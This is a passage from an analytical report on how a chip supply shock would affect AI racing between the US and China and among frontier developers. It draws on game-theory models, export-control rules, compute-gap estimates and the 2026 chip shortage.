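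The true effect would probably be weaker, because developers in this model gain nothing from serving customers. In a real shortage, customers would pay well for scarce compute, which would give developers a reason to sell it. But a shock that makes development safer can still encourage more racing. Gan finds a milder version of the same response when safety research becomes more productive, with developers speeding up and losing roughly 26–34% of the safety gain.

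### The fear of coming second

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are each able to deploy very powerful AI. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability q, in which case it creates value V. The state that deploys first keeps most of this value, and the other gets a share S. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

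- Going first: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- Going second: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so the size of the disaster does not affect a state's choice between going first and going second. Suppose V = 50, I = 10, D = 200, q = 0.8 and the second state gets nothing. Going first has an expected value of −10, and going second has an expected value of −40. Each state would rather deploy at a loss than let the other go first. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region".

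In this model, q rises with the time spent on safety research. If a delay raised q from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example, going first would be worth 15 and going second −20. Deployment would no longer have a negative expected payoff, which is an improvement, but the advantage of going first would grow from 30 to 35 because a safer AI is more valuable to win. As safety research nears completion, the gap between what states do and what would be best for both narrows, but the fear of coming second remains.

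Fear of AI itself doesn't weaken racing either, according to Tan. A disaster short of catastrophe might convince both states that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect their choice to race. If each state believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, a larger D makes it keener to go first.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy. The model compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that both wait. Tan contrasts this model with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which describes the choice before a race begins. In the RAND model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. A forced delay would matter much more if it returned the states to that pre-race situation, where neither assumes that the other is about to deploy.

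A severe chip shortage could weaken racing for a time. Tan argues that if a state can verify that its rival cannot deploy for a long time, it can stop worrying about being overtaken and wait until deployment is worth the risk. A shortage might provide that reassurance if the rival's chips are few and easy to count, but much less of it if the rival already has large data centres running or a hidden stockpile. Even good monitoring fails near the end of the race, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy first.

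The time available to respond to a rival also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because its compute would have kept growing, so the leader has less and less time to detect cheating and respond. If a supply shock stopped the growth of compute, this time would stop shrinking. The benefit depends on which country loses chips, though, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

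### When a state would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, while a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. A safe win is worth 1. The choice depends on four variables:

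- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 for no difference to 1 for winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is how bad that outcome would be, relative to the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty is how loosely the outcome depends on capability. If it is high, racing does less to improve a state's chances.

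The table gives the lowest cost of uncontrolled AI that makes a state pause, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the first row, the winner takes all and uncertainty is 0.1. Each other row changes one variable.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, uncertainty raised to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
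| Leader, with a capability gap of 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard, with a capability gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those ratios, each wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If one state is ahead and both put the ratio at 2.5, the leader pauses and the other races, hoping to overtake it.

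This model does not include calendar time either, and Roussel and colleagues list its one-off choice as a limitation. A delay that hit both states equally would change none of the four variables unless it changed what the states believe. An uneven delay would change the capability gap. A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, and a narrower gap does the reverse.

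Letting the more careful side keep its chips might not improve safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model how the price of compute affects spending on safety. They find that subsidising a much more careful competitor often improves safety, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often reduce it.

A long stall might also make governments doubt that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues describe their uncertainty variable partly in these terms, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. The favourable figures in the third row therefore show the effect of luck in a race that somebody will win, and don't show what would happen if governments doubted that anyone could win.

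Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes since 2023. This shift makes a moratorium more likely in their model but makes no difference in Tan's basic model. The results differ because Tan assumes the risk is the same whichever state deploys AI, whereas Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses might still win and that its AI would then be safe. If one state's restraint does reduce the danger, a delay that gave governments time to take the risk more seriously would weaken the race. A chip shortage would not by itself provide new evidence about that risk.

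### What a supply shock would probably change

| Quantity | Change that would help | Likely change under a supply shock | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development steps left before the prize | More steps | None, though each step takes longer | High |
| Current income relative to the prize | Higher | Somewhat higher until chips return | Medium |
| Value of a head start | Lower | Little change from lost time alone | Medium |
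| Share of the common hazard that each developer counts | Higher | None, if the same developers remain | High |
| Chance that AI is safe when deployed | Higher, which makes racing less dangerous but not less attractive | Higher, if safety research continues | Medium |
| What the second to finish receives | More | No clear change | Low |
| Confidence that a rival cannot deploy soon | Higher | Higher for rivals with few known chips, until supply recovers | Low |
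| Time to respond to a secret advance | Longer | Stops shrinking if compute stops growing, but could fall if a follower gains on the leader | Medium |
| Capability gap between states | Depends on which state is deciding | Depends on who loses chips | Low |
| Perceived cost of uncontrolled AI | Higher, if one state's restraint reduces the risk | Little change without new evidence of danger | Low |

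## Would a chip supply shock change who leads?

Nearly every plausible supply shock would hurt some competitors more than others. A developer with large data centres can keep training models without new deliveries, and a country with its own chip plants can keep adding to its supply of chips. Stockpiles of chips or components delay the shortage for those who hold them. A company that rents computing power abroad can lose access if another government changes the rules. A team used to working with few chips also has less to learn when chips become scarce.

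The US and China have different strengths and weaknesses in the AI supply chain. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with a "G7+" group of advanced economies at each layer. They rate the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and the two as level in AI models. A chip shortage and a shortage of raw materials could therefore move the lead in opposite directions.

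### The gap in compute and the gap in models

The US has an estimated six to nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) gives the highest figure, nine. Dan Wang's *America and China* (Freedom Frequency) puts the ratio at roughly seven, as do Epoch AI's figures for chips sold since 2022. The estimates differ partly because of definitions, such as whether China's total includes chips that its companies rent abroad.

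A lead in compute brings a smaller lead in research speed. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate assumes that the two labs' AI is equally capable and that research can't be perfectly split into parallel work. It implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a lab would need about four times the compute to work twice as fast.

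At 1.9 times the speed, an American lab would add almost eleven months of Chinese research to its lead every year. The lead in models is much smaller than that rate would suggest. Wang puts it at six to nine months. In October, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek put it at three to six months, according to reporting by The Information, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Copying probably explains much of the difference. Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, which they could still use during a chip shortage. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely.

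National totals can also mislead, because a frontier model needs many chips working together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute in at least one lab. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, but that a frontier model might need millions by 2030. China's own hardware is far from that scale. Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

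Pooling compute could help China considerably. If the Chinese lab in Parrack's comparison holds less than 29% of its country's compute, then China's combined compute would exceed the American lab's, though using all of it this way would leave none for serving customers. A supply shock would make pooling more useful because the largest American training runs would grow more slowly.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects the US-China compute gap to 2030 under two American policies. It compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

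| | Looser controls | Stricter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access to American chips | Chinese firms rent US compute through large American cloud companies | The US enforces limits on remote access and smuggling, and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
| Gap in 2027 | 7 to 1, the peak | 12 to 1, up from 6 to 1 |
| Gap in 2030 if China expands chip production successfully | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
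| Gap in 2030 if it does not | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Under strict controls, the result in 2030 depends mainly on Chinese factories. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that SMIC, the Chinese company trying to replace TSMC, will still be behind in 2027 and 2028. Both forecasts suggest that the larger gaps are more likely, although China could reach Rhodium's optimistic case without matching Nvidia. Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall somewhere between its two scenarios.

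### A shock aimed at one side

In November 2026 the US imposed a supply shock on China's AI developers. It had restricted direct chip sales since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

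Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on November 19:

- Anyone supplying AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model.
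- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Sales of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, except for qualifying American-owned customers.
- Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. The rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut this when the designer lacks US approval, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad.

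China got a large part of its chip supply through remote access. In October ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relaying the South China Morning Post, put that access at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Some developers depended on it far more than others. According to Parekh, Moonshot AI accessed most of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China and used them to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, while Huawei stands to gain customers.

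The shock went beyond what the rule itself covered. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had already reached China, and note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. Those chips and that gap in the law will soften the shock.

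Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17 if the US persisted. The same day, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China. Beijing was already blocking imports of Nvidia's chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. On November 23 the US Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

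China nevertheless held back, extending a pause on its export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a leadership congress in 2027, and his government is waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule. It is too early to see any effect on who leads in models, because existing data centres still have time to seek licences and models trained on rented chips will keep appearing for some months.

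### A shortage of one input

If a single input such as memory ran short, who got the remaining supply would depend on prices and contracts, and nobody would have chosen which country suffered. American chip designers buy nearly all of the fast memory used in AI chips, so they would lose most in absolute terms. But they are also rich and have long relationships with memory makers.

A global memory shortage would probably hurt China more than the United States. Huawei's chips need fast memory too, and Somala and Bye find that export controls already constrain the main ways Huawei could increase its output. In a shortage, Chinese buyers would get lower priority for foreign memory, and foreign suppliers would have even less reason to take legal risks for them. A shortage would therefore probably preserve or widen the American lead unless China could make enough memory itself.

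A shortage of raw materials could have the opposite effect. China dominates their supply, and its government could restrict exports without cutting off domestic factories. Its curbs on gallium and germanium exports, now paused, would work this way.

### Losing Taiwan

Many people expect a halt in Taiwan's chip production to hurt the US more than China, because the US would lose most of its new chips while China would keep its domestic output. On this argument, the US would lose its lead in AI because that lead depends on Taiwanese chips.

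After a supply shock, the US would still have its installed base of AI chips. If that base is nine times as large as China's, China would have to build eight times its current stock to catch up. China would also lose some of its own supply, because the Nvidia chips it rents, buys or smuggles are made in the same Taiwanese plants as those used in the US.

A rough calculation shows how long this advantage might last. If China has 1 unit of AI compute, the US has 9. Epoch AI's sales figures suggest that the US has 72% of the world's AI compute, which would put the world total at 12.5 units. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, chips added in the past year make up 60% of it, or 7.5 units. If Nvidia had made all of them, Huawei's output, at one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, would be 0.3 units a year. The table assumes that the US adds nothing after the halt, that China adds only Huawei's output, which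 is 0.3 units in the first year, and that both keep every chip they have.

| Years after the halt | US-China ratio if Huawei's output stays flat | US-China ratio if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

If other manufacturers replaced TSMC's output after 20 months, the shorter of the two recovery estimates given earlier, the US would still have five or six times China's compute. China would overtake the US only if the halt lasted much longer and China doubled its production year after year.

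The calculation favours China in several ways. Nvidia makes only part of the world's AI chips, so Huawei's true output is smaller than the calculation assumes. Some American production would continue in Arizona, and China would probably lose its rented compute as soon as a war began. But Chinese developers might get more out of each chip, and a war could damage American data centres or their power supply.

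After a halt in Taiwan's chip supply, the US would stay well ahead of China for years, because the ratio between them would fall slowly from its present level. But its lead might be much smaller than it would have been without a halt. Under strict controls and weak Chinese production, Rhodium projects a ratio of 17 to 1 in 2030. A halt at the start of 2027 would reduce that to about 4 to 1 by the end of 2030, if Huawei's output stayed flat. Under looser controls and equally weak production, Rhodium projects 5 to 1 even without a halt, so a halt would make little difference.

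### Would the state that is behind cause the shock?

A state that expects to lose a race may have reason to stop it. Suppose that winning rather than coming second is worth L to the trailing state, and that a halt in chip production would raise its chance of winning from p₀ to p₁ but do it total harm of K. The state gains from causing the halt if (p₁ − p₀)L is greater than K. If L is 100 and the halt raises the chance of winning from 10% to 15%, the state gains only if the harm is less than 5.

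For China, K would be enormous. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would risk war with the US and cut China off from Taiwanese chips and many of its trading partners. AI would have to be one of several reasons for doing either, and probably a minor one.

Halting TSMC's production also seems unlikely to improve China's chance of winning by much, because a halt acts slowly. If the Chinese government expected recursive self-improvement to decide the race within months, a halt would do little to help, because the American lab could keep using its existing chips. Sabotaging data centres would be more direct. If the decisive period were ten years away, a halt would have time to work, but China would also have time to build its own chip industry, at much less risk. The government would be most tempted if the decisive period were a few years away and it expected to fall further behind until then.

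Strict export controls make this temptation stronger. They increase the lead that China can expect the US to have in 2027, and possibly in 2030. They also give China less reason to want TSMC to keep running, since a Chinese company that cannot rent Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips in Malaysia has much less to lose from a halt. The November rule therefore removed some of what restrained China, but only a small part, because China's economy also needs many Taiwanese chips that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

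China's decision in November to extend the pause on its mineral curbs is mildly reassuring. Ending the pause would have been an easy and reversible way to cause a shortage. The Straits Times notes that China kept its options for retaliation open. Still, a government that won't yet restrict gallium over AI chips seems unlikely to start a war over them, though that could change if it came to see AI as decisive.

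The state that is ahead can also have reasons to cause a shock, as the November rule shows. Rhodium Group describes an argument, made by Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, that the US can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. On that argument, imposing a shock on a rival would be a step towards restraint at home, though the rival may see it as an attempt to win. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, similarly expects that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the US has defended its compute advantage.

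### Does a bigger lead make a race less intense?

In economic models, competitors usually try hardest when they are close together. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, showed that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. A leader far ahead has little to fear from one lucky step by its rival, and a follower far behind needs many lucky steps to win.

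A small example of this kind of race works like a tug of war. Two competitors each choose how much effort to make, and the first to get three steps ahead wins a prize worth 1. Effort x wins steps at an average rate of x and costs x²/2 per unit of time. Neither discounts the future. In the equilibrium where both compete, their efforts are:

| Gap | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
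| One step | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Two steps | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Total effort would more than triple if a shock let a follower two steps behind draw level, and would fall by more than two thirds if a shock opened the same gap between equals. The follower's effort falls fastest, and in the patent race model of Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, the follower can drop out entirely.

Parrack applies similar reasoning to the US. At equal capability, an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival could match that rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. It could also extend its lead by giving research twice as much compute as its rival has, and still have 43% left over. Parrack concludes that the US has enough compute to pace the frontier. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a capability gap also makes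 the leader more willing to pause, but it makes the laggard less willing.

These results are hard to apply to AI because several American developers share the American lead, and they are much closer to one another than they are to China. A shock that pushed China further back would remove one reason for OpenAI to hurry, but OpenAI would still face the same competition from Anthropic and Google. The wider lead could still make it easier to pass a common limit on how fast American developers advance, because opponents of such a limit often argue that China would catch up.

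China, the follower, shows little sign yet of giving up. According to Parekh, one researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. But Beijing has responded to losing access to foreign chips by pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that tighter export controls would only help China become self-reliant sooner.

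How long each side expects the lead to last may matter as much as its size. In the tug of war, a lead of two steps stays at two until somebody makes progress. A lead created by a supply shock can shrink as factories recover or the rival builds its own. The leader then has a reason to hurry while it is still ahead. Supporters of strict controls already argue that the US has limited time to use its compute lead. Under strict controls, Rhodium's projected gap of 12 to 1 in 2027 becomes either 17 to 1 or 5 to 1 by 2030. An American government that expected 17 to 1 could slow down without much risk to its lead. If it expected 5 to 1, and thought that recursive self-improvement could make a lead permanent, it would want its developers to move as fast as possible in 2027.

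## Would scarce computing power leave fewer frontier developers?

A chip shortage could change the race between companies even if it barely changed the race between countries, because a country can keep its lead in AI while some of its developers drop out. The compute shortage of 2026 gives some evidence of which developers would lose out, though it was milder than a supply shock because chip production kept growing.

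### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies were mainly short of electricity for their data centres. In 2026 they were short of chips, according to Huxiu's *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量”* (2026), a Chinese article with charts from the think tank Center for a New American Security. At the start of 2025, TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips. By the second half of the year it was running them at 100% or beyond, partly by postponing maintenance. In November 2025 its chief executive said demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could make. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity until 2028 and reserved a fourth plant in Arizona before TSMC had built it.

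Memory was also scarce. The fast memory in AI chips takes three to four times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves fewer wafers for ordinary memory. Prices for some ordinary memory rose more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the personal computer market to shrink by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported that packaging and memory bottlenecks were affecting cloud computing prices and other companies' access to AI chips.

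Chips normally get cheaper to rent as newer ones come out, but by spring 2026, Nvidia's H100 cost more to rent than it had a few years earlier.

*The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal in October, reported that venture-capital firms were advertising access to chips to attract startups. An executive at one rental company was travelling the world in search of spare capacity. The shortage also caused conflict inside companies. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, but less than two years later it cut one of his teams' compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

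By the end of November the shortage was easing. Anthropic was returning rented chips, and SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, had cut the rent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly 30%, according to Parekh. He expects the new American export rule to free more chips for American developers in the short term. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes signs that some startups had committed to more servers than they could use.

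### How scarcity sorts developers

A late buyer in 2026 often couldn't get more chips by offering more money. Makers of logic chips and memory sell mostly through long-term agreements, and TSMC reserves some capacity for steady customers even at a lower price. TSMC reportedly refused requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

Developers therefore compete by promising to buy years ahead. Anthropic has committed up to $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, according to *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*, a piece in saanyaojha's investment newsletter. Amazon has invested $5 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion. The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* reports that Anthropic's compute deals totaled $517 billion in 11 months. Few startups could make a credible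 promise on that scale. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but that may not hold for companies without Anthropic's revenue.

Buying compute in advance favours companies that expect fast growth. Anthropic had a reputation for caution about compute. When its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, it had to restrict customers' use of its Claude models at busy times and look for capacity elsewhere. A developer that had ordered far more than it seemed to need would have been better placed. If companies that are cautious about spending also tend to be cautious about safety, a long shortage would leave a less careful group of developers.

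Cloud companies that develop their own models can also decide how much compute to leave for others. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, cites a Financial Times report that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told staff to conserve AI usage. That limit affected access to a finished model, but a cloud company that wanted to hold back a competing developer could do much more damage by declining to renew that developer's lease on training chips.

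The largest developers have also begun seeking capacity that smaller ones might have used. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. In May, The Information's *Inside the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) described chip hoarding and startups desperate for capacity. Huxiu reports that universities and small companies were finding it harder to get compute for research.

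Even so, the shortage doesn't seem to have eliminated any leading American developer. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House Accord in late September, well into the shortage. A complete halt in chip production would be harder to survive. Contracts for chips not yet made would be worth very little, so a developer's position would depend on the machines already running and who owned them.

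### Rivals that rent to each other

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Musk had built, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Three months earlier, Musk had written that Anthropic "hates Western civilisation", according to Daily Maverick (2026). Google also rents from SpaceX. It pays $920 million a month and can leave at 90 days' notice from 2027, according to a SpaceX filing cited in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

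These deals can keep a developer in the race by giving it chips that it couldn't buy, but they can also lead the chips' owner to drop out. A company with many chips and a weaker model may earn more by renting the chips to a leading developer than by training on them, and a long shortage would make renting them out more attractive. The number of companies racing at the frontier could then fall without any bankruptcies. The owner would keep its data centres, though, and could start training again when the leases ended.

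### What keeps smaller developers alive

A small developer normally has to keep up with the growth in the leaders' spending as well as with their research. A halt in chip production would largely remove the need to match spending growth, because nobody could expand much. Training methods would still improve, and if the improvements halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute could reproduce the leader's current model in two years. The leader would have used the same methods to build a better model by then, but the smaller developer would not fall further behind for lack of new chips.

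A startup can build a product on a downloadable model without paying for a large training run, so it can survive as a business. This does not make it a frontier developer, and someone with many chips still has to train the next downloadable model. Distillation, which trains a model on the leader's outputs, narrows the gap at lower cost, but only while those outputs are available.

Developers with state backing don't have to earn back the market price of compute. China could concentrate its chips in one laboratory, and other governments could reserve some of theirs for a national project. A long shortage would therefore probably leave fewer private frontier developers, but at least one developer in each country whose government considered AI essential.

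### Would fewer developers race less?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn address this question in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35276). This is the study discussed earlier for its result on firms' resources. An article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) also covers it.

In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Firms that put more into speed reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner on average, but the exact date is random. The risk of catastrophe depends on how the first firm to reach AGI divided its resources. A catastrophe harms every firm; otherwise, the first firm wins a prize.

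Fragmentation, in which a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, has two opposing effects. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), in *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, explain them in the abstract of an earlier version. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence on who wins, which weakens its reason to hurry. But a firm's own haste causes a catastrophe only if that firm arrives first, and with more rivals this happens less often, so each firm has less reason to be careful. In the published paper, fragmentation shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. (The earlier abstract has the ratio of speed to safety falling, but since it also has the risk rising, this is probably a slip.)

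As a simplified example, suppose n developers share a fixed stock of compute equally, and each puts a share f of its compute into speed and the rest into safety. A developer's chance of finishing first is proportional to the compute it puts into speed, and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability f. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, every developer loses 1 in a catastrophe, and nobody discounts the future. In equilibrium, f = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

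| Developers | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff of each developer | Payoff from quitting while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With more than three developers, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet each still races. The study finds such a cutoff in its full model and calls it a critical market size. Dziuda explains that developers race "because other firms are racing." A developer that quits gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the others. The earlier abstract adds that countries also race to stop a rival from winning. Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025) proposes making each competitor that races at a loss liable for the damage it causes.

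A shortage could force out developers that would not leave by choice. If two of the five in the example remained and took over all the compute, the risk would fall from 29% to 20% and total speed would fall by 30%. Each remaining developer's expected payoff would rise from −0.14 to 0.20, while the payoff for each of the three that left would fall to −0.20.

A shortage would also reduce total compute, and the effect of that depends on the number of developers. When there are few, each expects to gain from AGI and responds to a delay by spending a larger share on speed, whereas each of many developers expects to lose from AGI and has less reason to hurry. These effects are small in the example. If the discount rate is 10% a year and a developer that put everything into speed would succeed in a year on average, halving everyone's compute would raise the risk from 21.4% to 22.1% with two developers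 and lower it from 28.2% to 28.0% with five.

Gan also finds that more labs make each lab race harder. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, an extra team can raise or lower the risk, depending on what the teams know.

### How two can race harder than five

Polborn, who co-wrote the study, reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each competitor chooses how many restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make a competitor stronger against rivals, but if any competitor passes an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer would choose a safer level than competing developers would. The risk is highest with two competitors and falls with each additional one.

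In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If a competitor with a 10% stronger technology would beat a single rival 57% of the time, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% with two competitors and 4.5% with five. If it would win 95% of the time, the risk is 42% with two and 32% with five. There is also always an equilibrium in which no competitor adopts any restrictions, because a careful competitor cannot reduce a danger that its rivals have already created.

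The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about who causes the catastrophe. In the 2026 study, it is the first firm to succeed, so a firm with many rivals will probably never suffer from its own haste. In Polborn's model, the least restrained firm determines everyone's risk, so a firm that shows less restraint than its rivals always raises its own risk, however many rivals it has. A gain in strength is also less likely to win the race when there are many rivals. The 2026 study fits better if recursive self-improvement makes the first success decisive, while Polborn's model fits better if several companies release similar systems within months of one another, as they do now.

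Polborn also finds that how much restraint competitors can sustain depends only on the one that values winning most. Losing several careful developers would therefore not make that developer more careful. Losing that developer could help a great deal, but contracts and wealth determine who survives a shortage, regardless of how much each developer values winning.

The intensity of the race depends on how close the surviving developers are, as well as how many there are. As in the tug-of-war example, competitors try hardest when they are level, so five developers with one far ahead could race less than two that are close together. Fudenberg and Koh also find that two firms can be enough for a perpetual race if the hazard rises linearly with distance above the safety threshold, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

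If only one or two frontier developers remained, they could charge high prices and decide which companies and governments got access to the best models. A government that relied on them for its economy and defence would find it hard to regulate them. The developers might be less accountable for the risks they took, even if they raced less.

### Which outcome makes agreement easier?

Two or three surviving developers would probably find it easier to agree on a slower pace than five or ten would, even if they raced just as hard without an agreement. Each would have fewer rivals to monitor, and its own restraint would affect them more. The 2026 study finds that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off.

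In the simplified example, a commitment by one developer works much better with two developers than with five. If one of two developers commits to halving its share for speed from 20% to 10%, its rival's best response is to cut its own share to 15.5%. Both benefit, with the first developer's payoff rising from 0.20 to 0.22 and its rival's to 0.38. If one of five halves its share, the others cut theirs only from 28.6% to 27.5%, and the committed developer's payoff falls from −0.14 to −0.16, so it would want the others to commit as well.

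Gan's model gives less reason for optimism about a lab acting alone. When one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their compute that goes to such research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. So even three labs would need an agreement that binds them all.

Competition law could make such an agreement harder. When two companies that dominate a market agree to slow down, they can look like a cartel, and Gan points out that even the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns. He suggests distinguishing rules on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A publicly funded developer might help without any agreement. The 2026 study finds that a cautious one could encourage private competitors to be more careful,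 but a state project meant to beat another country would not have that effect.

A small group of developers would also have to worry about companies outside it. Two surviving American developers might reach an agreement and still face a state-backed Chinese competitor. They would expect new competitors once chips became plentiful again, including former rivals that had kept their data centres and rented them out. An agreement would last longer if it covered those companies before they could start training again.

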